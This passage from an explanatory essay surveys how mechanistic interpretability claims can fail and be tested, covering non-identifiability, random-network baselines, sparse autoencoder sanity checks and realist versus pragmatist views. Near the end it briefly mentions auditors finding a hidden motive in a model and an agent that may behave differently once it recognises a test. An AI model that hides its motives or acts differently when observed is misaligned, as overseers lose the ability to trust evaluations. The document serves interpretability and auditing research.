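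But linear maps may not suit every network. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences non-linearly, although they know of no such case for a variable that affects the output of a large language model. Researchers also disagree about what counts as linear. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as a non-linear representation, while Geiger and colleagues appear to count the same research as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension.

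They also note that the maps in the theorem are contrived and say that Sutter and colleagues found them strikingly hard to learn. Sutter and colleagues did find this for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the other two algorithms for the same task had nearly perfect scores.

When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names left out of its training data, it no longer worked on an untrained language model, which showed that the earlier match was false. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well.

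Testing a map on new examples of the same kind as the training examples is a weaker test. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, the researchers also kept the test examples out of the maps' training. The non-linear maps still matched both formulas almost equally well, even though each network had learned to use only one.

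## How can loss, distortion and ambiguity be measured and reduced?

A wrong interpretation can pass a test for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sorts these reasons into four kinds of failure. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many spots that some matched by chance.

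| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the choice of data or random seed | Of 1,000 neurons unrelated to the ball in Pong, about 50 pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A linear rule rounds a single number to choose which of a lander's engines to fire |
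| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | "The agent follows the ball" and "the agent follows its opponent" |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another | A probe can read the ball's height from the network, so researchers claim that the agent steers by it |

More data and stricter statistics reduce estimation error, and a different kind of explanation can fix misspecification. To avoid a mismatch, researchers have to test the claim itself. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. First, it must be possible to read the property from the activations, which is the only condition a probe tests. Second, removing that information must make the network worse at its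 task. Third, copying the information in from another input must make the network more likely to treat the current input as having the property.

### Two sources of ambiguity

Non-identifiability is harder to fix, because more data of the same kind may never separate the rival explanations. It has two main causes.

*Underspecification* means that the evidence leaves too many explanations open. Suppose a log shows the delivery robot recharging at battery levels 1 and 3 and carrying on at 4, 6 and 9. The log doesn't cover the other five levels, so 2⁵ = 32 different rules fit it. If an engineer considers only rules of the form "recharge below level k", just one fits, with k = 4.

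Narrowing the class of explanations removes the ambiguity by assuming that the excluded explanations are false. A robot with a fault that makes it recharge at level 7 could have produced the same log, so the engineer should report the restriction as an assumption.

*Overdetermination* means that several mechanisms in the network could each produce the behaviour by themselves. For example, researchers sometimes disable an apparently important part of a language model and find that other parts compensate. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help researchers choose between two equally simple pathways that do the same job. They need to intervene in more ways to find out that both exist.

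### Questions, explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers specify three things before they explain a network: which questions the explanation should answer and how much each one matters (μ), which explanations they will consider (ℰ), and how they will measure a wrong answer (D). The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)],

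which is its average error over the questions, weighted by importance. The explanation is identifiable if only one member of ℰ has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore.

In an example adapted from the paper, an engineer claims that a robot stops for obstacles because of a number A inside its network. The network also contains a number B. Both are 1 when there is an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and the robot stops if either is 1. An obstacle is present 20% of the time.

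The engineer considers four explanations: the robot relies on neither number, only on A, only on B, or on both. To make predictions from an explanation, the engineer sets any number it leaves out to 0. The explanation's error is the share of these predictions that are wrong.

The engineer could ask only what the robot does in normal operation, or could also ask what it does when someone forces A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1, and give all five questions equal weight.

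| The robot relies on | Error in normal operation | Error over all five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither number | 20% | 52% |
| Only A | 0% | 20% |
| Only B | 0% | 20% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

"Only A" is wrong in two situations. With A forced to 0, it predicts that the robot will never stop, but B still stops it in the 20% of cases with an obstacle. With B forced to 1, it predicts that the robot will keep going when the way is clear, but the robot stops, so the prediction is wrong in 80% of cases. The average error is (0.2 + 0.8)/5, or 20%.

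In normal operation, preferring short explanations would make matters worse by rejecting the correct explanation and leaving "only A" tied with "only B". If B later got stuck at 1, the robot would never move, and an engineer who believed "only A" would look for the fault in the wrong place.

When some explanation answers every question perfectly, researchers can't reduce ambiguity by dropping questions, because every perfect explanation remains perfect. Adding questions may rule some of them out. The helpful interventions were obvious in this example, but finding them is an open problem in a large network, where a backup pathway may work only in some contexts.

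Several measures from earlier sections fit this scheme. A surrogate's fidelity is 1 − L when the questions are about which action the agent takes in a given state, and interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when they are about swapped activations.

The scheme also separates loss from ambiguity. If even the best permitted explanation has a high error, that kind of explanation loses information needed to answer the questions. If several explanations share the lowest error, the result is ambiguous. Distortion can occur later, when someone uses the explanation to answer a question that was not in μ.

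### Testing against a random network

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a method finds equally good explanations in a random network and a trained one, it has not shown that training produced the mechanism it describes.

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make N copies of the network with the same design but random weights.
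3. Repeat the whole method on each copy, which for a probe means training a new one.
4. Count the copies that score at least as well as the trained network. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well, the p-value is 4/101, or about 4%. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

In a trial of this test on BERT, an older language model, probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random copies at any layer. On a second task, identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

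The other layers may still contain information about grammar. Much of it is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers. Guessing is a poor baseline because comparing the network with it credits the network for information that was already in its input.

A third experiment used probes on the small language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. This time the random copies kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model had learned to represent more about location than its embeddings contained.

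Replacing all the weights with random values tests whether training mattered at all. Researchers can also keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the other weights, to test whether the later layers added anything.

An explanation that scores better on a trained agent than on random networks isn't necessarily the right one. For a Pong agent, "follows the ball" and "follows its opponent" could both pass this test easily.

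### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on normal language models and on versions with random weights. They then had a language model label the features and scored the labels. In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the normal ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest models.

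The scores fell to about chance in a control that gave a word a new random embedding every time it appeared. The labels for random models therefore described something real, but it could have been a pattern in the text that the random layers preserved.

Heap and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across different tokens, which did distinguish trained models from random ones. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of trained models but stayed lower in random ones, whose features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't show whether autoencoders find something extra in trained models.

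Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact but held some parts of the autoencoder at or near random values while training the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well labels predicted their features' activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

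The comparison is less damning than these figures suggest, because most of the closest matches came from a version whose feature directions could move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. When the directions were fixed, scores for reconstruction and for editing facts fell to about 0.6, well below those of fully trained autoencoders. Some of the measures can therefore detect what training adds, but they don't show that the model uses these features.

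Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. An analyst could therefore miss a rare but dangerous behaviour even when the autoencoder explains most of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

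### New situations and new interventions

Researchers can also settle on an explanation first and then check its predictions in situations they did not use to find it. These situations have to differ in kind from the original ones. Additional ordinary games of Pong would add little evidence, but games with an invisible opponent would distinguish between the two explanations.

If researchers choose a circuit because it passes a certain intervention test, passing that test again is weak evidence. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether a component is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Necessity is the share of performance lost when researchers disable the component, and sufficiency is the share that remains when they disable everything else.

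| Component of the stopping robot | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| A and B together | 100% | 100% |

Here, performance is the share of obstacles the robot stops for. Someone could report A as the cause after measuring only sufficiency, or dismiss it as irrelevant after measuring only necessity. High sufficiency with low necessity suggests a backup.

Barez and colleagues add a check for *specificity*, which compares a component's effect on the behaviour in question with its effects on other behaviours. A component that supplies power to the whole network would be necessary for stopping, but it would not explain how the network responds to obstacles in particular.

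### When do two methods count as two pieces of evidence?

Suppose two methods each wrongly support a false explanation 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will support it 4% of the time. If a shared flaw makes them err in the same cases, the rate stays at 20% and the second method doesn't help.

Two probes trained on the same ordinary Pong games are a poor check on each other, because both would confuse the ball with the opponent. A probe and an intervention are a better check because their assumptions differ more. To test a model's account of its own reasoning, Barez and colleagues suggest changing the information the account cites, comparing the account with evidence from other methods, and asking the question again in different words.

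Repeating one method with new random seeds is a weaker test. It can show that a result was a fluke, but a method with a systematic bias can give the same wrong answer every time.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds and data | Estimation error | Systematic mistakes |
| Random networks | Chance findings, and scores that don't reflect learning | Non-identifiability |
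| New kinds of situation | Misspecification, and rivals that predict different behaviour | Backup pathways that leave behaviour unchanged |
| New interventions | Overdetermination, and information that is present but unused | Rivals that only untried interventions would separate |
| Independent methods | Errors peculiar to one method | Errors that the methods share |
| A list of all surviving explanations | Non-identifiability | Explanations outside the class considered |

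### Reporting what survives

When several explanations still fit the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. Researchers should also report the lowest error they achieved, how much the result varies, which random baselines they used, and whether the claim is about prediction, causes or a mechanism.

A good report on the stopping robot, based only on its normal operation, would read: "A alone, B alone, or both could explain why the robot stops. We did not consider other parts of the network, and we did not intervene." An engineer could then see which experiment to do next.

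Listing every explanation that fits the evidence is practical only when researchers can search all the candidates. Even tiny networks can have thousands of valid circuits, and nobody can list them all for a large language model. Researchers can repeat the search with different settings and report the different answers, but there may be more explanations than they find. They could also assign each explanation a probability, but evidence that fits two explanations equally well does not change their relative odds.

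Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report unfavourable results and failures as well as successes. They admit that a full evaluation takes a lot of resources and that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary. Some checks take fewer resources. For example, random baselines for a finished network don't require retraining the network itself.

The formal scheme doesn't cover exploratory work, studies of what people understand, or systems whose inputs don't follow a fixed distribution. An agent can easily fall into the last group, because its actions affect what it observes next. An analyst can fix the distribution by studying a set of recorded situations, but the results may not hold when the agent encounters different ones.

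### Reducing ambiguity during training

Another option is to change the agent. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas argues that training rewards correct outputs and leaves much of a network's interior arbitrary. Two models can give the same outputs for infinitely many inputs but have very different gradients, and many explanation methods rely on gradients.

For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) never differ by more than 0.01, and they are equal whenever x is a multiple of π/100. At those points, the gradient of f is 1 and the gradient of g is either 0 or 2. Where the gradient of g is 0, someone using gradients to explain g could conclude that the input has no effect.

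Srinivas proposes penalising such roughness during training, which makes gradients less arbitrary. Srinivas suggests that similar constraints could also make internal features less arbitrary, but which ones would work is an open question. This approach can't explain an agent that is already in use, and a smooth network could still have two pathways that do the same job.

### Should an explanation be true or useful?

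Researchers also disagree about their goals, and therefore about how much ambiguity matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who take a realist position, argue that a network can handle new inputs because it has learned regularities, so its internal steps contain an explanation that researchers can extract. They therefore aim for faithfulness, not just fidelity. On this view, two incompatible accounts of the same steps are a sign that the work is unfinished.

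A good argument for learning why a model gives an answer is that its track record alone is not a good reason to trust it in unfamiliar cases. Someone who knows the reason for the answer can judge whether it still applies.

But realists need evidence that singles out the true mechanism, and current tests often don't provide it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and need for precision. Their approach relies on what they call a conjecture, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. It also covers only the network, so it may not explain an agent whose behaviour depends on tools or other agents.

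Oh argues in *Position*, a 2024 workshop paper, that an approximate explanation can be justified if researchers define its limits and test it. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models that they know are false in some respects, and people trust experts whose accounts of their own decisions are partly reconstructions. For example, a medical model might suggest that a certain protein matters in a disease, and a laboratory could check this even if the explanation had misdescribed the model.

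This argument is less convincing for agents. In Oh's cases, researchers use the model to learn about nature, and an experiment on nature can correct a bad explanation. When researchers study the agent itself, misdescribing its mechanism is the error they want to avoid. Oh also limits the argument to predictive models used in science and excludes generative models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatist view, but a stricter one. It argues that no single explanation is right for every purpose, but that once researchers have fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, which explanation is best is a matter of fact. It warns that a method can appear useful by chance, so claims of usefulness also need to be checked against random baselines.

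### Is detailed reverse engineering worth the cost?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that any explanation of a leading model short enough for a person to understand will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a kilobyte of explanation, about a billion times less. The article adds that if a few simple rules could capture what the model does, engineers would not have needed such a large model.

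The essay also gives examples of interpretability research that yielded little for the effort. A Google DeepMind team spent months tracing how a large model performs a single task, and the neurons it found explained less when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after a simple baseline detected harmful requests better. AI Frontiers recommends studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons instead, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking every molecule.

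An explanation doesn't have to cover a whole model to be useful. A one-sentence explanation about the opponent's paddle was enough to find and fix the fault in the readable Pong agents. Interpretability research has also produced some useful results since the essay appeared. For example, natural language autoencoders helped auditors find a hidden motive, though most of those audits still failed. The objection about unusual cases also still stands. Broad patterns need testing too, because changing one can steer a model through a pathway that is normally dormant.

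### Equally useful until something changes

Suppose a company's coding agent asks for permission before deleting anything in a folder called "production", the only folder without backups, and never asks elsewhere. It may ask whenever a deletion would be irreversible, or it may be reacting to the word "production". Both explanations predict every case in the log, and both support keeping important files in that folder.

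The company then decides to rename the folder "live". If the first explanation is right, it can leave the agent's permissions alone, but if the second is right, it should withdraw the agent's permission to delete files before changing the name.

A realist would say that one explanation was always false. A pragmatist could answer that the company had left an important question out of μ, and that the two explanations are no longer equally useful once someone asks about a new name. Both would accept the same experiment, renaming a copy of the folder to see whether the agent still asks. A sceptic could point out that this experiment doesn't require looking inside the agent.

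The three positions lead to different decisions when nobody knows what will change, or when a realistic trial is impossible. The company can test a new name only if someone thinks of it. An agent that recognises the copied folder as a test may behave differently there. Evidence about what the agent responds to internally is most valuable in such cases, but also hardest to check.
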